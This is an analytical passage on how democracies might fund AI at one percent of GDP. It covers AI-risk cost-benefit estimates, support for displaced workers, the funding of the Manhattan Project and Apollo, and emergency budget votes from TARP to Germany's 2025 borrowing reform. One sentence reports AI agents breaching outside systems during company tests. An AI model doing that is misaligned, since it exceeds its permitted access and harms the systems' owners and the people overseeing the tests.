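Jones argues for spending much more to reduce the danger from AI. He thinks it worth paying $100,000 per person to remove a 1 percent risk of death. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per head, close to the 5 percent he gives. This is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. One percent of GDP costs about $850 per person per year, or $17,000 over the twenty years. To be worth that, the programme would have to remove 0.17 percentage points of risk, about a sixth of the total.

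The argument depends on whether money can reduce the risk that much. Jones's model assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. On these assumptions, the recommended spending in the March 2025 draft is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was too small or the money did too little to reduce it.

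These results look too generous. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but if a life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000. The draft's model appears to compare one year's cost with ten years' benefit. With the full cost included, the first dollar would return about 40 cents, and the best budget for a 1 percent risk would be zero.

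But the return rises with the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If the risk within the decade were 5 percent, the first dollar spent would return about two dollars, and a budget well above one percent of GDP would be justified. Jones's case is therefore much stronger for people who put the risk at several percent than for those who put it at one percent. It also depends on a guess about how much safety a billion dollars buys, which nobody has measured.

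Jones cites related work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who use ordinary cost-benefit analysis and arrive at a much smaller budget. They propose measures against AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear war that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. The AI measures are mainly research on safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley assume that all the measures together would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost.

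But $400 billion over a decade is about 0.13 percent of GDP a year, and AI would receive only part of it. Shulman and Thornley also expect returns to fall steeply once governments have paid for the best measures. Their argument supports spending far more than governments do now, but nowhere near one percent of GDP on AI.

Legislatures spend much less than even this. For example, the president's 2027 budget request includes $27 million for the federal centre that tests AI models. Cost-benefit analysis has little influence on such budgets, because American agencies use it mainly to judge regulations, and Congress doesn't have to fund a programme whose benefits exceed its costs. Everyone benefits a little from a lower risk of catastrophe, so few people have a strong reason to lobby for it, and voters cannot see the disaster that a programme prevented. The probabilities come from expert judgement,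 with no past catastrophe of this size to check them against, so a sceptical legislator can divide the risk by ten and conclude that the programme isn't worth the money.

Warnings from the industry have not changed this. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for slower AI development that month, and that companies disclosed new cases of AI agents breaching outside systems during tests. Republican senators still blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

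### Support for displaced workers

Helping people who lose their jobs to AI has the broadest political appeal of the three purposes. In December 2026, a task force run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington research group, and Nvidia published its final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026), its 19 recommendations range from labour statistics and education to worker support and the distribution of economic gains. The task force wants government, employers and others to design or begin these measures within one to two years.

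The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce is working on similar questions. Its leaders are Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican former Speaker of the House. Its members come from business, labour, universities and government. The commission plans to prepare policies for several possible AI futures, which makes sense because nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate.

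Income support could easily absorb one percent of GDP. At $30,000 a year each, $310 billion would support about 10 million displaced workers, or roughly 6 percent of the American labour force. Unlike a crash programme, this would need no new chips, power plants or scientific breakthroughs, and the recipients would live in every congressional district. The cost would rise and fall with the number of people who needed help.

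A special benefit that legislators created for workers displaced by AI could reasonably count as spending on AI, but ordinary unemployment insurance would not, even if AI caused most of the claims. Unemployment benefits also rise automatically when people lose their jobs, so an increase might be weak evidence of what legislators were willing to approve.

The table puts the sums on one scale, using a $31 trillion economy.

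| Proposal or scenario | Purpose | Per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| USCC | Build AGI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, Manhattan scale | Build AI | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Epoch AI, Apollo scale | Build AI | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Situational Awareness, if $2 trillion over five years | Build AI | $400 billion | 1.3% |
| Shulman and Thornley | Reduce AI, pandemic and nuclear risks | $40 billion | 0.13% |
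| Jones, if spending removes a 1% risk | Reduce AI risk | $1.55 trillion | 5% |
| $30,000 each for 10 million workers | Support the displaced | $300 billion | 1% |

### Objections to a state-led project

The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and everyone involved would know whether it worked. AGI may have no equally clear test of success. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House on AI, responded to the commission's 2024 recommendation with *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, published in Hyperdimensional. He suggested that AGI might be more like electricity or the computer, which armies use everywhere but do not usually think of as weapons, and he doubted that a "Manhattan Project" for electricity would have made sense. He also complained that the commission's report, at nearly 800 pages, offered no justification for its first recommendation.

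Supporters could suggest that Congress tie payments to tests of AGI, since the commission defined it. Legislators would still have to keep deciding whether to pay for the remaining work, because the definition requires outperforming the best humans at every task, and useful systems would appear long before anything met that standard.

Ball also asked what the government would add to an industry that already leads the world. Officials would have to choose between AI companies' competing technical approaches and decide whether their many foreign employees could stay. Aschenbrenner's answer is that the government would add security, because he thinks only the state can protect AI systems from a determined foreign intelligence service. This is his most persuasive argument for government involvement, but it supports vetting staff and guarding data centres, which would cost far less than buying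 the computers inside them.

A single national project would also concentrate power in the executive branch. Aschenbrenner thinks leaving that power with private chief executives is more dangerous, because governments at least answer to courts and constitutions, and generals can refuse illegal orders. But a government that replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems would depend on fewer people who might refuse. Companies can also refuse the government. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance. Merging the leading developers into one national project could remove that check. Congress could make funding conditional on outside inspection, although the secrecy Aschenbrenner wants would make inspection harder.

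Other critics worry about provoking China. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist accused the commission of calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". If Congress announced a crash programme, China might start one in response, and Ball doubts that the United States would necessarily win, because China could gather its chips and build power supplies faster. Levin and Maas warn that governments can cooperate on AI while AGI looks distant, but their incentives could change suddenly once they believe that enough money would produce it.

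Kuiken replies that the United States should assume that China can surprise it at any time, so it needs to act early. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a clear lead has time to slow down and solve safety problems. That works only if the country knows how far ahead it is, and Kuiken warns against relying on the intelligence agencies to notice a Chinese advance.

The case for racing has also become harder to make since the companies began to slow down. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising a slower pace and paused training of its strongest models. Congress would be paying for speed that the leading developers now consider dangerous. Supporters could argue instead that a state project would let the government set a safer pace, but then the government might not need to spend as much on chips.

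### Forecasts

Forecasts of a state-led project are scarce. A commenter on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion of the recommendation, pointed to a Manifold prediction market on an American project. Trading was thin, so even a clear price would have been weak evidence. Aschenbrenner's prediction is more useful because it has a date, the end of 2028, which is still two years away. But a joint venture in which the government supervised the companies and the companies paid for the computers would fit much of his description, even if Congress never appropriated the trillions.

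## How were the Manhattan Project and Apollo paid for?

People who want a very large public AI programme often point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and to Apollo, which put Americans on the Moon. Neither cost as much as one percent of GDP in any year. The Roosevelt administration hid the bomb's funding in the war budget, so almost none of the legislators who voted for it knew what it was for. Congress paid for Apollo openly, but most Americans doubted that it was worth the cost, and its budget was falling well before the first landing.

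### What the two programmes cost

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009). In its most expensive year, it took about 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending. Apollo cost $19.4 billion from fiscal 1960 to fiscal 1973. It also peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, in fiscal 1966, but that was 2.2 percent of federal spending because the government was much smaller relative to the economy than it had been during the war.

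The service gives 1946 as the bomb's peak year, which is probably a mistake. If a programme takes 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP, federal spending must be around 40 percent of GDP. That was true in 1944 and 1945, but by fiscal 1946 the share had fallen to about a quarter. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944 as the peak. Its total of $1.89 billion is lower because it covers spending only through the end of 1945.

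Even the higher total is slightly less than one percent of a single year's GDP at the time. A government that spent one percent of GDP on AI for one year would therefore spend more, relative to its economy, than the United States spent on the entire bomb project.

Sources that put Apollo's peak at 0.8 percent of GDP count all of NASA's spending, as Epoch AI does when it calculates an Apollo-scale AI budget. NASA spent about $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966, but some of that went to weather satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research. The 0.4 percent figure counts only the $3.0 billion in Apollo's own budget lines, which slightly understates the cost. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* adds ground facilities, salaries and overhead, for a total of $25.8 billion for the whole programme, a third more than the official total. If these additions raise the peak year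 by the same proportion, Apollo reached about 0.5 percent of GDP.

| | Total cost | Peak share of GDP | Peak share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $1.9–2.2 billion | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo | $19.4–25.8 billion | 0.4–0.5% | 2.2% or more |
| All of NASA, 1960–73 | $49.4 billion | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| AI at the threshold | $310 billion a year | 1% | about 4% |

An AI programme at the threshold would take about the same share of federal spending as NASA once did, as the last column shows. But it would take a larger share of discretionary spending, about 17 percent today compared with about 7 percent for NASA in 1966, because mandatory spending has grown as a share of the budget since then.

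Apollo's total cost is closer to what AI advocates have in mind. Casey Dreier, who compiled The Planetary Society's figures, calculates in *Project Apollo 1960–1973* that a programme taking the same share of the 2020 economy would cost $655 billion. That is about 3 percent of one year's GDP, spread over more than a decade, while the project behind Cotra's threshold would spend 5 percent in five years.

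### Hiding the bomb in the Army's accounts

President Roosevelt paid for the early atomic research out of discretionary funds. By December 1942 the scientists wanted to build factories, and those funds were too small. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, estimated that a bomb would cost $400 million, of which $315 million would be new money. He warned Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (Wellerstein 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). He also feared that a committee would think an atomic bomb was science fiction. Bush suggested that Roosevelt instead ask Congress for a sum to spend as he saw fit.

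Roosevelt approved the Manhattan Project on 28 December 1942. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the War Department paid for it from appropriations for the Army Corps of Engineers and from an account called "Expediting Production", a name that could cover almost anything that got weapons to soldiers faster. When the department needed more money, it asked Congress to enlarge those accounts. In closed sessions, officials told a House appropriations subcommittee that a secret project was one reason the sums were so large, but they didn't say what the project was. The full House and Senate then voted on enormous military bills with few separate items.

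By 1944 the project needed more money than the department could quietly divert. In February Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and Bush met with the three leaders of the House. Stimson and Bush briefed four senators in June. New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson reconstructed these meetings and describes them in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One senator learned of his meeting by telephone an hour beforehand and was told not to tell even his staff where he was going. The leaders agreed to put $800 million for the bomb into the "Expediting Production" account. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody asked about it.

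Sources disagree about how much the leaders understood. Drawing on General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and other experts, the Congressional Research Service describes them as "completely in the dark" when they gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque. But Elmer Thomas, one of the four senators, wrote in his memoir that he was astonished to learn about fission and a bomb of such power. Groves may have been describing Congress as a whole, which knew almost nothing.

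By early 1945 the secret was becoming hard to keep. Patterson wrote in his memorandum that the project employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion so far, and that members of Congress were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. The War Department had already turned away Harry Truman's Senate committee on war spending when it wanted to visit the plutonium works in Washington state. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan who liked to inspect military sites for waste, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson proposed to show him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel toured the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after Roosevelt's death.

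Secrecy also made it easier to overspend. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) points out that the bomb cost five times Bush's estimate, and that the extra money came without public debate. If the programme had been open, officials would have had to explain each increase to Congress, though in wartime Congress might well have agreed.

All of this depended on a war the country was already fighting. US military spending was around $80 billion a year, so the $800 million was about one percent of it. Going by Brookings' figures, the Army spent three times as much on tanks as the government spent on the bomb. Government censors could keep the story out of newspapers. Legislators also had good reason to trust Marshall, and because their voters supported the war, they could vote for a military bill whatever the bill contained.

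Nobody could hide one percent of GDP in the same way today. That is a third of the defence budget and about three times what the United States spends on all its intelligence agencies. Congress still approves classified programmes, and Edmondson thinks senior committee members can keep secrets. But reporters and foreign governments would notice a programme that bought hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips and power equipment.

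### How Congress voted on Apollo

President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human in space. At first almost nobody objected. According to *Progress in Washington*, a chapter of a NASA history, the House voted 343 to 0 in May 1962 to authorize NASA's budget for the next fiscal year. An authorization sets the most an agency may receive, and a separate appropriation supplies the money. The final authorization was $3.7 billion, about twice the previous year's budget. William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, wanted a commission to study whether the Moon programme would leave the country short of scientists. The Senate rejected the idea 83 to 12.

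NASA's funding rose and fell quickly, according to its official budget tables. Fiscal years then began in July, so the first Moon landing, in July 1969, came at the start of fiscal 1970.

| Fiscal year | Apollo ($ billion) | All of NASA ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1963 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| 1964 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 1965 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 1966 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 1967 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 1968 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
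| 1969 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1970 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

These are sums Congress approved. NASA's total cash spending peaked in fiscal 1966, a year after its budget authority did. By the year before the landing, Apollo's appropriation had already fallen a third below its peak.

Opposition was stronger in the Senate than in the House, which passed a $5.18 billion authorization by 389 votes to 11 in May 1965. One of the eleven, the Iowa Republican H. R. Gross, wanted to pull back on "this moonshot business" until the country had its spending under control, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The First Major NASA Appropriation for the "Moonshot Program"*. In the Senate, Proxmire proposed cuts year after year, and J. William Fulbright, an Arkansas Democrat, came close to cutting Apollo's budget by a tenth in 1964. Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, has the results of six attempts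 to cut the funding.

| Senate vote | Proposed cut | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1962 | NASA, to below the president's request | 4 | 66 | 6% |
| June 1964 | Apollo, by 10% ($268 million) | 38 | 42 | 48% |
| July 1965 | NASA, by 5% | 16 | 61 | 21% |
| August 1966 | NASA, by 3% ($156 million) | 31 | 52 | 37% |
| October 1967 | NASA, by about $100 million | 30 | 36 | 45% |
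| June 1968 | NASA's total authorization | 33 | 38 | 46% |

All six failed. Support for cutting NASA more than doubled between 1965 and 1968, although part of the increase may be because Proxmire was asking for smaller cuts. A 5 percent cut is harder to vote for than the 2 percent he proposed in 1967. Fulbright's narrow defeat shows that many senators had doubts long before the Vietnam War became expensive.

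The failed amendments suggest that Apollo's funding was safer than that of the space programme as a whole. For fiscal 1968, Congress cut the president's request for Apollo by only about 2 percent. It cut Apollo Applications, which was meant to find further uses for the rockets and spacecraft, by 31 percent, and gave nothing to a planned series of robotic Mars landers. Legislators were willing to finish the Moon landing Kennedy had promised, but not to start new projects. That would be a problem for an AI programme, which would have no clear finish because there will always be a more capable system to build.

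Some of the decline was planned. The Planetary Society explains that a space project's costs normally peak before its first mission, when engineers are designing and testing the hardware. Apollo's budget would therefore have fallen in the late 1960s even with universal support. But NASA's total budget fell too, and no programme of similar size replaced Apollo. In 1973 NASA stated in its budget proposal that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money.

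### What the public thought

Apollo was less popular in the 1960s than it is often remembered to be. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003), Roger Launius, a space historian at the Smithsonian Institution, reports that only one poll that decade found a majority who thought Apollo was worth its cost. That poll, from the time of the first landing in July 1969, put the figure at 53 percent. Throughout the decade, between 45 and 60 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. Only one survey, in October 1965, found that more than half thought the government should pay to send astronauts to the Moon.

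Poll answers varied with the question. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16 percent wanted to increase it, while about half wanted neither or had no opinion. Three and a half years later, 40 percent wanted cuts and 14 percent wanted more. The public was unenthusiastic, but most people were not demanding that Congress stop the spending. They ranked space below priorities such as job training and cleaner air and water.

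Experts also objected. Scientific American reports that many scientists thought human spaceflight was expensive, dangerous and largely symbolic, and that many military leaders wanted the money for other purposes.

Launius attributes the decision to go to the Moon to Cold War politics, with space serving as a substitute for military confrontation. Apollo is therefore a borderline example of what a legislature would do without a visible military threat. No Soviet attack was imminent, and a lunar lander would not have stopped one, but legislators had treated the Soviet Union as an enemy for fifteen years and could present a vote for NASA as a vote against the Soviets. Without that rivalry, Apollo would probably have received much less.

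NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, gives some idea of how much less. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) estimates that, in 2025 dollars, Apollo cost about $290 billion up to its first landing and Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by its own. Spread over roughly a decade, the Artemis figure is about 0.03 percent of GDP a year. Artemis needs less money partly because engineers have already solved many of the problems. Still, China also plans to land astronauts on the Moon, and Congress has not responded with a budget close to Apollo's.

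### How far the comparison with AI holds

The political attractions of a large AI programme are similar to Apollo's. The rival is now China instead of the Soviet Union, and politicians who call for AI leadership appeal to the same national pride. An AI programme would also bring money to particular districts, as Apollo did. In fiscal 1963 alone, Congress authorized $328 million to build launch facilities, mostly in Florida. Tennessee, which gained from the Manhattan Project, is now trying to attract nuclear investment again. According to the Nuclear Museum, its governor is using a $50 million fund to recruit nuclear companies, and Oak Ridge is a natural site for them. Data centres are less useful to politicians because they employ few people once built.

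A national AI project would also resemble the Manhattan Project in spending most of its money on industrial equipment and much less on scientists. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) shows that about 80 percent of the bomb's cost went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and only 4 percent on the laboratory at Los Alamos. Epoch AI assumes that a national AI project would spend 80 percent of its budget on hardware.

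The comparison is weaker on goals, because AGI may have no test of success as clear as a Moon landing. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen of the RAND Corporation and Craig Martell, a former head of AI at the Pentagon, treat this as a reason not to copy the Manhattan Project. They argue that AI has many uses, unlike a bomb, and that a secret military project would make the public distrust the technology. They prefer an open programme modelled on Apollo, which would pay for education, safety research, shared data, power plants and uses of AI in health care and government. Such a programme would have more supporters than a single giant training run. But it would lack what protected Apollo in 1967, a promise so specific that Congress would have been embarrassed to break it.

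The role of private industry is an even bigger difference between these projects and AI. In 1942 no company was producing bomb-grade uranium for its own customers, and in 1961 no company was planning to sell trips to the Moon. The government was the only buyer, so neither the bomb nor the landing would have happened if Congress had refused to pay. Companies will go on building AI even if Congress refuses to pay for it.

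The Congressional Research Service compares the two programmes with the energy research that the United States funded after the oil embargo of 1973. That research resembles AI more closely, because it had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including cheaper energy, greater security and less pollution, and because private companies would have to sell the results. President Carter called the effort the "moral equivalent of war", but spending peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP in 1980 and fell through the decade as oil became cheaper. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress had created to back projects that industry thought too risky, closed in 1986. Congress still kept funding energy research, which cost an average of about $3 billion a year from 1974 to 2008. The total was $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than Apollo's $98 billion.

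## When have democracies passed one percent of GDP in a hurry without a war?

The atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the energy research of the 1970s each cost less than one percent of GDP a year. Emergency laws have cost far more. Since 2008 the US Congress has passed at least four that cost more than one percent, two of them within three weeks of the event that prompted the vote. European governments also exceeded one percent in 2022. Most of the money went to people, companies and local governments that were already losing income. Congress has never spent that much on a technology programme, even during a pandemic.

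### Why budgets drift and then jump

Most budgets start from last year's figure and change a little. In Denmark, the median change across government programmes between 1985 and 1986 was 1.4 percent (Breunig 2006). But in the same budget, spending on energy and the environment fell by more than 20 percent, while the foreign and justice ministries gained 13 percent.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Legislators can pay attention to only a few issues at a time, so they leave most budgets to specialists who make small adjustments. When an issue reaches the top of the agenda, legislators may change its budget drastically. In *A general empirical law of public budgets*, Bryan Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues found that budget changes in many Western democracies follow a power function, meaning that most are small and a few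 are very large. This was true under both presidential and parliamentary systems.

A power function makes large jumps rare, but much less rare than a bell curve does. If budget changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, a rise of 50 percent or more would happen about once in 3.5 million budgets. If the odds instead fell with the square of the size of the change, a rise of 50 percent would be only 25 times rarer than a rise of 10 percent.

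Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, found that US government spending grew exponentially in three periods between 1791 and 2010, separated by wars or economic collapse. Spending grows exponentially if each budget is last year's plus a fixed percentage.

If the president's $2.8 billion request for AI research grew by 10 percent a year and the economy by 4 percent, the request would take about 84 years to reach one percent of GDP. Reaching that level sooner would require a jump in spending.

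In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that large changes like these happen when three independent streams in politics come together, in what he called a window of opportunity. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the three streams. In the first, people come to see a situation as a problem that government should solve. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. The third is politics itself, including elections and the public mood. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that somebody needs to have a solution ready because attention soon moves elsewhere, and that most windows close before anyone uses them.

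A sudden disaster can create an opportunity to change policy. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, use the term "focusing events" for events that are sudden, rare and harmful. These events can expose a policy failure and give campaigners a reason to mobilize, though their effect differs between fields and over time. Covid-19 fits the definition imperfectly, because it spread over weeks and harmed every district at once, but it led governments to spend more than any hurricane or oil spill has.

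These theories explain jumps in spending after the fact better than they predict them. They still give reason to examine what happened to the money after a window opened, and which windows produced no money.

### The emergency votes compared

The table shows the number of days from the trigger to the decisive vote in the lower house. The shares are for the most expensive year unless otherwise noted. For the German energy vote, the trigger is the halt in gas deliveries through the Nord Stream pipeline.

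| Case | Trigger | Days | Share of GDP | Lower-house vote | Main recipients | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Lehman Brothers fails | 18 | 4.7% authorized, 3% paid out in total | 263–171 | Banks, carmakers, an insurer | Two years of new aid |
| US stimulus, 2009 | The same crisis | 151 | 2.7% | 246–183 | Taxpayers, states, the unemployed | About two years above 1% |
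| US CARES Act, 2020 | Pandemic declared | 16 | 7.5% | Voice vote | Households, firms, hospitals | Mostly one year |
| US American Rescue Plan, 2021 | The same pandemic | 364 | 5% | 220–211 | Households, states | About two years |
| Euro-area energy support, 2022 | Russia cuts gas supplies | 51 (Germany) | 1.9% | Coalition majority (Germany) | Energy users | About two years |
| German infrastructure fund, 2025 | US support for Europe in doubt | 18 | 0.9% on average | 512–206 | Public works, states, climate fund | Twelve years planned |
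| US Korean War build-up, 1950 | North Korea invades the South | About 90 | 9 points above the pre-war level | Very large majorities | Armed forces, arms makers | A decade or more |

### Banks, stimulus and cheques

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. Within a week, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft bill asking for $700 billion to buy troubled assets from banks. Treasury staff had prepared a rescue plan called "Break the Glass" in April, so in Kingdon's terms a solution was ready. The House still rejected the bill on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205, and the stock market had its worst day since 1987. The Senate added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance, and the House passed the new version on 3 October.

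Congress authorized far more for the rescue than it eventually cost. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024), Congress's budget analysts, calculated that the Treasury paid out $444 billion and lost $31 billion, mostly through grants to prevent home foreclosures. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023), a summary by Congress's audit office, notes that legislators cut the ceiling to $475 billion in 2010. As a share of a year's GDP, Congress originally authorized 4.7 percent, the Treasury paid out 3 percent, and taxpayers lost 0.2 percent.

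Legislators could not have known that the loss would be so small. *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*, from the budget research group CRFB, reports that the official estimate was $356 billion in April 2009. The small loss did not make the programme popular either. The Los Angeles Times' *TARP program to cost U.S. taxpayers $25 billion, CBO says* (2010) called it "widely reviled" even as the estimated loss fell to $25 billion. Treasury support for AI companies could be just as unpopular, even if it came as loans that the companies repaid.

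In February 2009 Congress passed a stimulus that it expected to cost $787 billion over ten years, about half of it in fiscal 2010. Most of the money went to tax cuts, aid to states and benefits for the unemployed. The Obama White House counted more than $90 billion for clean energy, and about $21 billion went to research and development. These sums overlap, and together they come to at most 14 percent of the package. If Congress passed a $2 trillion stimulus in the next recession and gave 14 percent of it to AI, AI would get $280 billion over several years, which is less than the threshold requires in a single year.

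Democracies spent the largest sums during the pandemic. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and on 27 March Congress passed the CARES Act, worth about $1.6 trillion in that fiscal year alone. The Senate vote was 96 to 0. The law sent $1,200 to most adults, raised unemployment benefits, and gave small businesses loans that they did not have to repay if they kept their staff. The cheques alone cost about $290 billion, or 1.4 percent of GDP. Congress had sent out tax rebates in 2008, so legislators and tax officials already knew how to send people money.

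A year later, the American Rescue Plan passed without a single Republican vote, although it paid for many of the same things and Covid had by then killed more than half a million Americans. Legislators from both parties had voted for relief when the economy was collapsing, but they stopped agreeing once it had begun to recover.

### Energy bills in Europe

When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, euro-area governments spent heavily to hold down energy bills. Checherita-Westphal and Dorrucci (2023), in *Update on euro area fiscal policy responses to the energy crisis*, put the support at 1.9 percent of GDP in 2022 and projected 1.8 percent for 2023 and 0.5 percent for 2024. The *European Fiscal Monitor* (EU IFIs, 2023), published by Europe's independent budget watchdogs, reported a lower average of 1 percent of GDP in 2022 across 27 countries.

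Germany made the largest commitment. On 21 October 2022 its parliament, the Bundestag, approved €200 billion, about 5 percent of a year's GDP, mainly to cap what households and firms paid for gas and electricity. It also suspended the debt brake, the constitutional limit on borrowing. The opposition wanted relief too but objected to the method. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2022) records the conservative Mathias Middelberg complaining that the government was asking for a sack of money to keep in its cellar while it worked out what to do with it. At the time, the gas price cap was only a proposal from an expert commission. Otto Fricke, speaking for the coalition, replied that citizens and companies needed to know before winter that the money was there.

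A parliament in a hurry will therefore approve a very large sum before seeing the details, which might help an AI programme with a vague plan. But Fricke could say who would receive the money and roughly when, which would be hard to do for most of what a state-led AI project would buy.

Governments also made the relief broad. Checherita-Westphal and Dorrucci estimate that only 12 percent of the euro-area support planned for 2023 was means-tested. Other definitions of targeted support gave shares between 10 and 30 percent. Economists usually consider broad relief wasteful, but it gives most voters a direct reason to support it. About 43 percent of the money was tied to energy prices through price caps, so part of the cost fell when prices did.

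Higher energy bills don't always lead to spending on the scale of 2022. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the Strait of Hormuz then closed, which sent oil and gas prices up sharply. Bruegel's *2026 European energy crisis fiscal response tracker* (2026) found that by mid-June European governments had committed €11.8 billion, almost half of it in Spain. That is about 0.05 percent of the combined GDP of the EU and Britain. For the earlier crisis, Bruegel's *National fiscal policy responses to the energy crisis* (2021) counted €651 billion in its final update in 2023. The 2026 figure covers less than four months and leaves out measures without a stated cost, so the true gap is smaller than it looks.

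### Germany's 2025 borrowing reform

In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution to allow much more borrowing. This borrowing is harder to explain as relief for people in trouble, because much of it pays for long-term investment.

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 109, 115 und 143h)* (2025) makes two main changes. The first exempts combined spending above 1 percent of GDP on defence, civil protection, intelligence, the protection of information systems and aid to countries under illegal attack from the debt brake. The second allows a fund of up to €500 billion for infrastructure and climate protection, which the government may commit over twelve years. Spread evenly, the fund comes to about €42 billion a year, or a little over 0.9 percent of Germany's 2025 GDP.

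The vote came less than four weeks after Germany's election on 23 February. On 28 February, President Trump quarrelled with Ukraine's president in front of cameras at the White House. The Bundestag first debated the amendment on 13 March (Bundestag, 2025) and approved it on 18 March. Delfs, Nienaber and Kowalcze report that 512 of 733 members voted in favour, 23 more than the necessary two thirds. Friedrich Merz, the incoming chancellor, had campaigned on keeping the debt brake. He held the vote in the outgoing parliament because two parties that opposed his plan would have held more than a third of the seats in the new one.

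Merz needed the Greens' votes to reach a two-thirds majority, and Noerr's *German Bundestag approves exemption from the debt brake for defence spending* (2025) reports that the bill changed significantly in negotiations with them. The final text sends €100 billion to the government's climate fund and another €100 billion to the federal states, whose governments also had to approve the amendment in the upper house. Two fifths of the €500 billion fund thus went to a Green priority or to governments that could help block the amendment.

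The resolution that the Bundestag passed with the amendment cites Russia's war and the change of government in Washington as reasons to spend more on security. It also cites the need for modern infrastructure, partly because an army depends on roads and railways. Germany faced something close to a visible military threat, though Russian troops were not about to enter the country, and the infrastructure fund might not have passed without that threat. Defence spending is also rising by more than one percent of GDP. BNP Paribas' *Charts of the Week* gives the government's goal as 3.5 percent of GDP in 2029, up from 2.4 percent.

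#### How much of the money is new?

The government had spent €51.1 billion from the fund by the end of July 2026, almost a year after the fund started, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Zehn Prozent des Sondertopfs für Infrastruktur aufgebraucht* (2026). That is around 1.1 percent of a year's GDP, close to the one percent threshold.

But much of this replaced investment that the government would otherwise have paid for from its ordinary budget. Höslinger and Lay (2026), in *Monitoring der Investitionen des Bundes*, compared actual investment with what it would have been if the ordinary budget had continued to devote 9.7 percent to investment, its 2015–2024 average. They found that nearly two thirds of the fund's new debt, excluding the states' share, had not led to additional investment. Using another method, the figure was three quarters. If the two-thirds figure held for the whole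 fund, only about 0.4 percent of GDP would be additional investment.

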